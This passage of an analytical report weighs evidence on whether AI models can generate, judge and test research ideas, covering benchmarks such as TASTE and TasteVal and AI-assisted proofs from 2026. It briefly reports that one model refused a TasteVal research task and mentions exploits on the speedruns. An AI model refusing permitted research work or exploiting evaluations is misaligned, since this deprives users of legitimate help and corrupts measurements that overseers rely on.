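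These factors multiply, so 6.7 × 3.0 × 1.6 gives the overall speedup, up to rounding. Counting the minutes saved would be misleading. Imported ideas save 38 minutes in the table and invented ones less than one, but only because the invented ones come last, when there is little time left to save. Logarithms give a fairer comparison because they add up:

$$\frac{\ln 1.6}{\ln 31}\approx 0.14.$$

Invented ideas account for about a seventh of the progress by this measure, and imported ideas for more than half.

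So most of the speedup came from applying other people's work, which a well-read model should be good at. Even an invention can combine existing ideas. For example, Bigram Hash Embedding, one of the records that counts as invented, combines a 2017 idea about storing word representations with ideas from a recent system by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

But the speedrun probably overstates how much a field can progress by importing ideas. Contestants started from a 2019 model, so they had years of published research to catch up on. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. A company at the frontier has fewer published ideas left to import.

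The 1.6x figure also leaves out much of the value of the rare ideas. The only invention among those first 20 records, Muon, spread to far larger models. The classification ends before Brunborg's record of October 2026, in which one idea cut the time by a factor of six, nearly as much as all the imported ideas combined. The PhD student was right that a few ideas matter enormously, though this doesn't show whether models can have them.

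Agents share the credit for four of the 77 records, each time with a human contributor:

- Hiverge's agent improved how the program splits training across GPUs and adjusted its skip connections.
- Intology's agent, Locus, merged several steps of the error calculation into one piece of GPU code.
- Aster Lab's agent made another piece of GPU code use memory more efficiently.
- Dualverse's agent, Station, raised the minimum learning rate and had the model train on short sequences first. It also noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

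All four ideas were imported or adapted, and none counts as deep. This is only weak evidence that agents can't invent, because if a third of recent records are inventions, four picked at random would include no inventions about 20% of the time. It is also unclear how much the human partners directed the work, or how many failed attempts came before each success.

### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

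A more direct test is to have people and models propose ideas on the same topics and see whose are better. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) did this with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Of these, 49 wrote ideas, and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. The model's ideas scored higher than the human ones for novelty (5.64 against 4.84 out of 10) but slightly lower for feasibility.

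The comparison was a little unfair to the people, most of whom rated the ideas they submitted as about average for them. The model's apparently inventive ideas also came from a narrow range, since only about 200 of the 4,000 candidates it generated for each topic were distinct.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers tested whether the ideas worked. They recruited 43 experts and randomly assigned each of them an idea from either a person or the model. Each expert spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper about it, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

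Random assignment makes this a much better test than the first one, but it covered only 43 projects and the ideas came from a 2024 model, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about today's models. Reviewers overrated the model's ideas until somebody tried them, so a study that stops at expert ratings of proposals is still likely to make models look better than they are. Much newer models may also be weak at producing ideas, since *TasteVal* found no invented methods in their work.

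### What the proofs of 2026 add

AI systems have most clearly had unusual ideas in mathematics. Matrix multiplication is again a good example. Its exponent, ω, is the number for which multiplying two large *n*×*n* matrices takes roughly $n^\omega$ operations. Strassen's method shows that ω is at most 2.81, and repeated use of AlphaEvolve's method for 4×4 matrices lowers that bound only to 2.79. In November 2026 OpenAI published an AI-written proof that ω is exactly 9/4.

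A search like AlphaEvolve's could produce only half of that result, because scoring programs can turn up a faster method but can't show that no faster method exists. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had expected any proof of this kind to be nearly as hard as P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, also recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that ω was 2, so a system that could only repeat the prevailing view would have been trying to prove something false.

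The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day that month, make a similar point. The problem concerns two sums that look almost the same:

$$\det(A)=\sum_{\sigma}\operatorname{sgn}(\sigma)\prod_{i} a_{i,\sigma(i)},\qquad \operatorname{perm}(A)=\sum_{\sigma}\prod_{i} a_{i,\sigma(i)}.$$

The determinant and permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix are both sums over all the ways of picking one entry from every row and column. They differ only in that the determinant gives half of the terms a minus sign. This small difference seems to make the permanent far harder to compute. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a power of *n*.

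Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}} = n^{\,c(\log n)^{1/3}}$$

for some positive constant *c*. The exponent on the right keeps rising with *n*, so the total eventually overtakes any fixed power.

Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs of VP ≠ VNP first compress the problem and then use diagonalization. Diagonalization, which builds an object that differs from every item on a list, is one of the oldest techniques in the subject. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, the research program Ketan Mulmuley developed to attack this question. According to a Chinese newspaper report by Zhang (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thinks the work goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had. It seems an idea can be a recombination and still be deep,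 which makes the question of whether models "merely recombine" less interesting than it first appears.

In October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson (2026, *The Mathocalypse*) that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". This was a first impression on the night of the release, and Moshkovitz still thought a more natural proof might exist.

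#### What the people contributed

People seem to have contributed very little of the argument for VP ≠ VNP. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic credits an internal research version of Claude with discovering the result, writing the paper and producing the computer-checked proof. Anthropic staff helped with the presentation.

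A result about graphs from the same day is closer to the design of practical algorithms. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. It runs in time proportional to the size of the network and needs no random choices, a combination researchers had wanted for decades. In a passage Aaronson quotes, they write that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the argument and then simplified it.

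The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was much more of a collaboration. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced it, had wanted to solve the problem since childhood. In the announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he chose to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the right analogous situation, after which "Claude began to leave me in awe".

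One of Claude's contributions concerned a chain of transformations known as theta lifts. The proof had to imitate a property that is hard to find in the whole numbers, and each lift supplied a little of it. For a sum over numbers up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of length √*X*, so the chain grows with the problem. Alpöge expected this detail to astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge also admits to little mastery of one of the main areas the proof relies on, so Claude can't have been filling in details that Alpöge already knew.

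Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that the AI could not have produced the proof alone and needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Human choices did shape the early part of the work, but the timeline Alpöge published covers about six weeks rather than months, from October 6, when OpenAI released a result that Alpöge built on, to November 16.

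An earlier attempt gives some idea of what Claude could do with less expert direction. In August 2026 Anthropic published a paper, with Claude as its author, on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee, posed the problem and guided the investigation, and Claude produced the argument. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended byproduct of a request to resolve the hypothesis, which Claude couldn't do at the time.

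The hypothesis was resolved three months later, but by then the model, the available mathematics and the human partner had all changed, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference was due to Alpöge. Marcus's broader claim about what AI can't do alone looks doubtful, though, because a proof of VP ≠ VNP followed within days and needed far less human input.

It is still hard to judge how original the Riemann proof is. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein had two independent checkers go through it and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that they found no errors. But no person has read it all, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".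 The proof may turn out to rest on one beautiful idea or on a huge number of competent steps.

### When a test costs a training run

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to anything that can definitely be tested, including making AI better at making AI. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, rejects Yudkowsky's pessimism about safety but accepts that leaps in AI research will soon follow those in mathematics.

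There is a good case that scaled general reasoning can produce new research ideas. The proofs are strong evidence that models can have deep or unusual ideas, and there is no obvious reason why a system that can find a new graph algorithm could never find a new optimizer.

The hard part of producing new ideas in AI research is testing them. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof step by step, so a model can confirm one lemma before building on it, and a finished proof remains valid. A training run gives only noisy measurements of one idea at one scale. A bad result may just be due to a bug, and a good result may not carry over to a larger model.

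The questions also came from mathematics, where Riemann and Valiant had stated them precisely long before any AI system attempted them. Yu and Qiu (2026) point out in *More Than Can Be Said* that most research agents start work only once someone has made the question explicit, whereas human research often begins with a vague sense that something is off. They built a system that asks a researcher about that feeling, looks for a hidden assumption to break, and turns the result into a proposal.

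On their benchmark, it scored 4.25 for novelty, compared with 3.67 for simply prompting a model. But these are again scores for proposals, and Si and colleagues found such scores unreliable. A language model also wrote the first drafts of the benchmark's "vague human feelings", so it's doubtful how closely they resemble real ones.

The cost of testing changes which ability matters most. Suppose researchers try each idea on a small model at a cost *s*, and a fraction *r* of the ideas pass. Each idea that passes then gets a full-scale run at a cost *C*, and a fraction *q* of those hold up. The average cost of one success is

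$$\frac{s/r + C}{q}.$$

Xu and colleagues say that testing one architecture takes tens to hundreds of GPU-hours. At 50 GPU-hours and $2 an hour, a small test costs $100 (*s*). Their success rate was 105 in 1,350, so *r* is about 8%. Finding one idea that passes the small test therefore costs about $1,300. If a full-scale run costs $1 million and one in five of these ideas succeeds at that scale, each success costs about $5 million, nearly all of it spent on full-scale runs.

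With these numbers, a model that halved the cost of finding promising ideas would save about $3,200 per success. A model that raised the survival rate from one in five to two in five, by predicting which ideas would hold up, would save $2.5 million.

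## Judging whether an idea makes sense and is worth pursuing

When experiments take a lot of time or computation, researchers have to judge ideas before testing them. They have to decide whether a proposal is coherent, meaning that the experiment would test the hypothesis and the planned conclusion would follow from the results. Separately, they have to decide whether it is worth the time and computation. For example, a careful study of whether chatbots answer better when users call them by a different name could be coherent but not worth a month of work.

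Deciding what deserves effort is a large part of research taste. *TastyBench*, a December 2025 attempt to measure taste in models, divides it into strategic and tactical taste. Strategic taste means picking a good problem and noticing when an odd result is worth following up. Tactical taste means designing an experiment that distinguishes between hypotheses and interpreting ambiguous results.

### Whether a proposal holds together

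Models tend to approve too many research proposals. *SoundnessBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether proposals were sound and compared their answers with labels derived from reviews at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. On average, the models accepted 92% of the sound proposals, but also 74% of the unsound ones. With a stricter prompt, they accepted only 20% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36% of the sound ones.

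The stricter prompt made the models harsher but no more accurate. Given equal numbers of sound and unsound proposals, they would be right 59% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 58% with the stricter one. Some models do considerably better than others. GPT-5.4 would be right about 70% of the time with the ordinary prompt.

Automatic reviewers also miss specific errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems on 115 papers, each with one error planted in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews, though none of the systems ran on a frontier model. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which expert human reviewers also missed major errors and recommended flawed papers. It notes that GPT-4 did better when asked to look for errors than when asked for a general review, so the 27% may partly reflect the instructions.

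A proposal's coherence can be easier to check when it states in advance which observation would prove it wrong. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, had four frontier models write proposals in this format. The models ranked in a stable order across 1,200 blind comparisons, and the differences came from the quality of the proposed tests and metrics, not from fluent writing. Checking whether an observation would contradict a hypothesis takes ordinary careful reasoning, which fits the same-operations reading, but this check doesn't settle whether the hypothesis was worth testing.

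### Why choosing can be harder than proposing

Judging a research proposal can be much harder than coming up with one, because it requires forecasting the result of an experiment nobody has run and then deciding how much that result would matter. In mathematics, by contrast, checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

Forecasts are also less useful when good ideas are rare. Suppose one idea in a hundred is worth pursuing, and a judge classifies both good and bad ideas correctly 80% of the time. The share of approved ideas that are good is then

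$$\frac{0.8\times 0.01}{0.8\times 0.01+0.2\times 0.99}\approx 4\%.$$

The judge has quadrupled the share of ideas worth pursuing, but only to 4%. A model that proposes ideas can make up for a low success rate by trying again, but asking a judge again helps only if its mistakes are random. If the judge is biased toward fashionable topics, its repeated judgments will have the same bias.

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, found some evidence that models are better at proposing experiments than at choosing among them. Six frontier models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small follow-up experiments in sets of five. Separate agents carried out all the experiments, and three models rated the results. They judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. But the proposing agent's favorite of its five was the highest rated only 38% of the time, compared with 20% expected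 from a random pick. Choosing the experiment the agent had listed first worked about as well as choosing its favorite. All the ratings came from models and there was no human comparison, so people might do no better.

People find it difficult to judge whether a research idea makes sense and is worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) describe entering two AI-written proposals, which they had picked as the best of 40, in a real selection round for Anthropic's research fellowship in December 2025. The selectors, who didn't know that an AI had written them, ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

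One explanation for the difficulty is that this judgment is tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, draw the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the sociologist Harry Collins. Collins added that some tacit knowledge belongs to a community rather than to any one member. Kannegieter's objection about unwritten expertise applies here, because if experts can't explain why they reject a proposal, their reasons never appear in the text a model learns from. The published record is also lopsided, since people rarely write papers about the ideas they dropped.

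A model might learn researchers' judgment from records of their decisions, even if nobody explained the reasons behind them. Language models learned grammar from sentences written by native speakers, most of whom can't state its rules. Researchers leave similar evidence of their judgment, including which papers journals accepted and which ones others cited.

### How models compare with safety researchers

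TASTE tests how well general-purpose models already judge AI safety proposals by checking how often they prefer the same ones as experienced researchers. Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 (typical AI output) to 5 (the level of a full-time safety researcher). Four people scored each proposal.

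At first the researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time, when coin flips would match 50%. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each person's revised preferences with those of the other pair of researchers, so partners could not raise the agreement rate by compromising. Agreement reached 68% among judgments that a researcher marked as strongly confident, and around 80% when the two proposals' scores also differed by at least two points. The final benchmark limited how often any proposal could appear and had 92 pairs of proposals, drawn from 50, with an estimated human accuracy of 77%.

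Much of this increase came from selecting which judgments to count. Across all confidence levels, agreement after discussion was 49%, slightly lower than before, though discussion may have helped people recognize which of their opinions were reliable. The 77% therefore applies to cases where an expert was sure and saw a large difference, which are easier than a research manager's choice between two good proposals.

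The discussions also give some reason to doubt that taste is a single body of unspoken knowledge. Baig and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 classify the causes of 129 disagreements. About a quarter came from unclear writing or from someone misreading a proposal. Another 44% arose because people had different expectations about what would work, or weighted importance, novelty and ease of completion differently. People could state these differences well enough for a model to sort them into categories.

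Fable 5 had the highest score of the 19 models tested. It agreed with the researchers' labels 48% of the time at low reasoning effort and 60% at maximum effort. With only 92 pairs, the standard error for a model that guesses is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{92}}\approx 5.2\text{ percentage points}.$$

If 19 models guessed independently, the best would typically score about 60%, so Fable 5's headline result is weak evidence on its own. The models' ranking also depends on the prompt. Opus 5 scored 51% when it had to predict a particular researcher's preference and 62% when it gave its own.

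Stronger evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Extra effort raised its score by a similar amount, from 46% to 58%, when it rated proposals one at a time. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, but only 31% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The models were instructed to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but many of their explanations relied on this. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on these 18 pairs by an average of 17 points. So part of the gap between the models and people came from a failure to follow instructions.

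Models may also fail to use judgments they are able to make. When Fable 5 rated which proposal in each pair was more novel, its novelty ratings matched the researchers' preferences better than its importance ratings did. Yet its own choices closely followed its importance ratings and had almost no relation to its novelty ratings. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found a starker gap. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of 40 open research questions to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this plain. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately and had larger gaps. Someone who reads only a model's ordinary answers may therefore underestimate its judgment.

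A score based on expert preferences can show whether a model could usefully stand in for a colleague's feedback, but not whether that feedback is right, because nobody carried out these proposals. The experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and a single researcher labeled 38 of the 92 pairs. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Excluding them lowers estimated human accuracy to 70% and raises Fable 5's score to 62%, which cuts the gap from 17 points to 8.

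Such a score also has a ceiling. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and two experts each find it with probability *a*, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$a^2+(1-a)^2=0.77,$$

which gives *a* ≈ 0.87. On these assumptions, a model with perfect judgment would match the experts' labels only 87% of the time. A model that scored much higher would have learned the experts' mistakes.

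### Learning from citations and journals

*TastyBench* uses citations in place of expert opinions. It ranks 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning by how fast they gathered citations in their first 15 months. Models read a description of each paper's core idea, with the results removed, and chose one paper from each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, and longer summaries didn't help much.

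The paper concludes only that the models don't have superhuman taste. It suggests that citation speed may partly reflect researchers' prestige or access to computing power. Every paper in the sample had succeeded, so the test can't show whether a model would recognize an idea that will fail. No people took the test, so we don't know whether anyone can do it.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on citations at a much larger scale. They define a paper's impact as the total number of citations it is expected to receive over all the years after publication, and taste as the ability to recognize and propose ideas with high impact. This makes taste measurable, but a paper that hundreds of others cite to criticize also counts as having high impact.

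The training data came from about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had many more citations. A model read the titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and received a reward for picking the more-cited paper. The accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model improved from 69.7% to 82.7%, counting an answer only if the model picked the same paper when the order was swapped. The model also improved on papers from 2025 and at predicting ICLR review scores. It improved even when both papers were linked to the same faculty member, so it had learned more than which authors are famous.

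But GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored 81.6% without any of this training, so it already had nearly all of the ability. This fits the transfer reading but seems hard to reconcile with the poor results on *TastyBench*. The most likely explanation is that abstracts usually report how well a method worked, and *TastyBench* removed that information. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on *TastyBench* once it could read introductions and methods sections, which often hint at results. Recognizing a promising idea before the experiment is harder than recognizing a successful paper from its abstract.

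Tong and colleagues used a judge trained on citations to train a second model to propose ideas. The second model wrote several follow-ups to a paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. A panel of three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. Most of that gain didn't depend on citations, because training with an ordinary model as the judge produced a 73% win rate. Nobody carried out the ideas, and in Si, Yang and Hashimoto's experiments, model-written ideas lost their lead over human ones when researchers carried them out.

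Gong and colleagues used journals' decisions instead of citations, and studied eight social sciences rather than AI research. They reduced recent articles to short pitches that gave the research question and theoretical framing but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. They then fine-tuned small models on a few thousand examples per field to predict which of four prestige tiers the journal belonged to. The best model's accuracy in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for random guessing.

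For management research they also recruited people, including 48 journal editors and editorial board members:

| Judge of management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| 11 frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Individual expert, average | 36.2% |
| Best of the 11 frontier models | 38.8% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers, without ties | 40.8% |
| Majority vote of experts, without ties | 41.6% |
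| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The table understates how well the frontier models judge pitches. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier. The models did much better when they only had to say which of two pitches was stronger. GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and 76.0% for GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning. The frontier models could rank pitches fairly well, and much of their weakness was in judging where journals draw the lines between tiers.

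### Quality or the habits of reviewers

These results are strong evidence that models can learn a judgment that nobody has written down. The experts in Gong and colleagues' study agreed on tiers barely more often than chance, yet small models learned to predict journals' decisions better than those experts could. This is possible because the models train on thousands of decisions. A standard that a field applies for years affects decisions throughout that record, while one careless reviewer affects only a few.

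Gong and colleagues also argue that people and models judge better when they don't spell out their reasoning. A model trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing scored 40.3% on the management pitches, well below a directly fine-tuned model. But this effect may be specific to one training setup, because Tong and colleagues' judge learned well while reasoning before it answered, and Fable 5 improved on TASTE when it reasoned for longer.

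It is less clear that the models learned to recognize quality. Training on many decisions averages out reviewers' random mistakes but keeps the ones they share. If a field's reviewers undervalue unusual work, a model trained on their decisions will undervalue it too. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental research.

Habit seems to explain a good part of their result. Journals care a great deal about methods and results, and the pitches contained neither, so a model that predicts the tier from what remains may be relying on the topics and phrasing that prestigious journals favor. Gong and colleagues reply that models without fine-tuning would do better if surface cues were enough. This isn't convincing, because those models had not been trained on which cues went with which tier.

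Rewriting the pitches is a better test. When Gong and colleagues shortened them to brief statements of the idea, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model seems to have relied heavily on wording, while the larger one had learned more about the ideas. Even so, the larger model averaged 37.9% in the other seven fields, so most of what it had learned was specific to management. Standards also change over time. A model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 gave too many recent pitches the top grade and scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer data.

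Rewording ideas can't reveal every shortcut a model uses to compare them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that restating the winning ideas hardly affected its trained models, but most of the models favored newer ideas in the easiest comparisons. Guessing that the newer idea will do better may be reasonable in a field that improves every year, but it doesn't require judging the idea itself.

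The difference between quality and habit matters most for the rare ideas that account for much of a field's progress. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models identified the right tasks and methods but rarely proposed the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use. In blind reviews, experts gave the lowest marks to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. Most of those ideas were probably weak, but reviewers with conventional tastes would also mark down an excellent idea that their field had overlooked, and no one could detect the mistake from their ratings or from a model trained on them.

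In AI research, unlike most management research, researchers can run many experiments within hours and score a model's choices by their results, as *TasteVal* does. This works for judging choices between experiments on a given problem, but it may take years to find out whether the problem was worth choosing. Until then, the opinions of other researchers are most of the available evidence.

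## Designing experiments and interpreting results

Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, because reasoning can't supply facts that nobody has observed yet, such as whether a new optimizer still helps in a model a hundred times larger. A better reasoner needs fewer, because it can narrow the possibilities beforehand and choose more informative experiments.

Knowing which experiments will be informative comes partly from experience. A brilliant chemist who moved into AI would bring useful general habits, such as changing one thing at a time, but wouldn't know which learning rates are plausible or which gains usually vanish in larger models. Research taste is therefore partly a stock of experience in one field, and it loses value as the field moves on. If a fraction *d* of the stock goes stale each year and nothing replaces it, the share left after *t* years is

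$$(1-d)^t.$$

If *d* is one third, less than half of the stock is left after two years. Reading the whole literature gives a model a large stock of knowledge at once, but that knowledge starts to become outdated as soon as training ends, and AI research moves quickly.

General reasoning would need to be supplemented with recent experience of AI experiments, which is a problem for the transfer reading. It is less of a problem for the replacement reading, because models can gain experience too. Many copies of a model can run experiments at once and pool everything they observe, while people have to pass on what they learn by talking and writing.

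There is some evidence that field knowledge matters separately from reasoning. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on predicting the results of changes to AI systems, using more than 2,600 records of real experiments. Adding research knowledge could improve a model's ranking of the changes more than switching models or increasing reasoning effort did. But if a model can use knowledge it is given, the experience models lack may be fairly easy to supply.

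### How TasteVal separates judgment from coding

Besides ranking experiments, a researcher has to learn from each result and decide what to try next. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research built *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, to measure this whole loop. Its eight tasks include choosing pretraining data, pretraining and fine-tuning language models, modeling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. The task details are secret so that solutions don't end up in training data.

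One task that was designed but left out illustrates the difficulty. The researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million for training a small, fixed model. The score is the model's average error, with each language weighted equally. An equal share would be about 56 million tokens per language, but the pool contains only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so filling that share means repeating the Zulu text four or five times. It isn't obvious whether to do that or give some of the share to other languages, or how strictly to filter out spam when there is so little text. Testing any of these options uses GPU time.

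Two agents divide the work so that the measurement doesn't depend on coding ability. The model under test is the Researcher, which describes each experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports the results. It may not interpret the results or suggest what to try next. If a description leaves out an important decision, the Researcher has to rewrite it. The Researcher sees its score on a validation set, but the final result comes from a hidden test set.

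A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours in total. Only time when the GPU is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so the time a Researcher spends thinking between experiments counts only towards the 120.

For comparison, 24 human experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford directed the same Coder under the same budgets. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each model's result is its average over six attempts per task. A model that equals the baseline therefore does about as well on average as the best expert who attempted the task, which is a higher standard than matching a typical expert.

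The split between Researcher and Coder doesn't seem to hold models back. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs as a single agent, it performed about as well as when it directed a separate copy of itself.

### The compute multiplier

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, which compares how much experimental computation an expert and a model need to reach the same score:

$$M=\frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}.$$

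Here *C*(*s*) is the number of GPU-hours used to reach the score *s*. Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so *s* is the final score of whichever did worse, and that run counts as having used its whole budget. If the expert's run ends after 40 GPU-hours with a score that the model passed after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. If the model's run ends after 40 GPU-hours with a score that the expert passed after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25x.

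A 2x multiplier means reaching the same result in half the time on the same GPU. It doesn't mean that half as many GPUs would be enough, because the experiments run one after another. Extra GPUs would allow more experiments at once, but not more rounds of learning from one result before choosing the next experiment.

The measure works badly when one side is far ahead. Once a model has beaten the expert's best score, scoring even higher doesn't change its multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result into expert units.

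The table shows results and final scores for some of the models. A deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
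| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. It ran on seven of the eight tasks because it refused the other, but restricting the comparison to those seven barely changes its multiplier. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and their multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude. It is fairly safe to conclude that the best model at least matches strong specialists on problems like these, but the exact figure of 2.3x is much less certain.

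An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including the Coder and the GPU, while an expert's run cost $9,123. An audit found no rule-breaking in the final submissions of the newest models, so cheating doesn't explain the result. Jaffe and Sherburn credit the lack of rule-breaking partly to careful prompts and task design, so the exploits found on the speedruns may persist.

### Reaching the same score sooner

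Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 that month, it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0. The faster rate holds under many changes to the analysis, including comparing every model directly with the experts. However, the final score doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant change in its growth rate.

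Both can be true because progress within a run slows down. The first few experiments usually bring large gains and later ones bring small gains, so a Researcher that works twice as efficiently doesn't finish with twice the score. A rough rule fits most of the table:

$$\text{final score}\approx 1+0.15\log_2 M.$$

Each doubling of the multiplier adds about 0.15 to the final score. This rule predicts scores of 0.24 for GPT-4, 0.72 for GPT-5.2 and 1.18 for Opus 5.5, all close to the measured scores, but its prediction for o1 is far from the measured score.

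The multiplier rose about ninefold in the two and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then about eightfold in the roughly nine months from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5. Each jump added between 0.4 and 0.5 to the final score. Because the score started at 0.22 before the first jump and 0.70 before the second, the first tripled it and the second raised it by only about 60%. The second gain therefore looks modest as a percentage, even though it came much faster.

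By this calculation, the final score's doubling time should have fallen slightly, from about 18 months to about 13. A change that small is hard to detect with so few models. Jaffe and Sherburn's test for a change in speed put the most likely date on the same day in December 2025, but the result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). The data therefore don't show that the final score kept growing at its old pace.

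Reaching a result in less than half the time is very valuable to a lab that is short of computation and knows roughly what result it wants. The final score matters more to a lab that needs a result its best people couldn't reach at all, and on that measure Opus 5.5 led the experts by only 14%.

### Telling a real gain from noise

Models still did worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. Training the same model twice with different random seeds gives slightly different scores. In the strongest human runs, the experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any smaller gain from a single training run. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. It also bundled several training runs into each experiment and seldom stopped one early, except when the pipeline had a bug.

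Suppose repeated runs of the same program vary with a standard deviation of σ, and a change truly improves the score by δ. If a researcher runs each version *n* times and compares the averages, the chance that the better version looks worse is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right),$$

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. When the noise is as large as the improvement, a single run of each version gives the wrong answer 24% of the time, and getting this below 5% takes six runs of each. When the noise is only a fifth as large as the improvement, one run of each is plenty.

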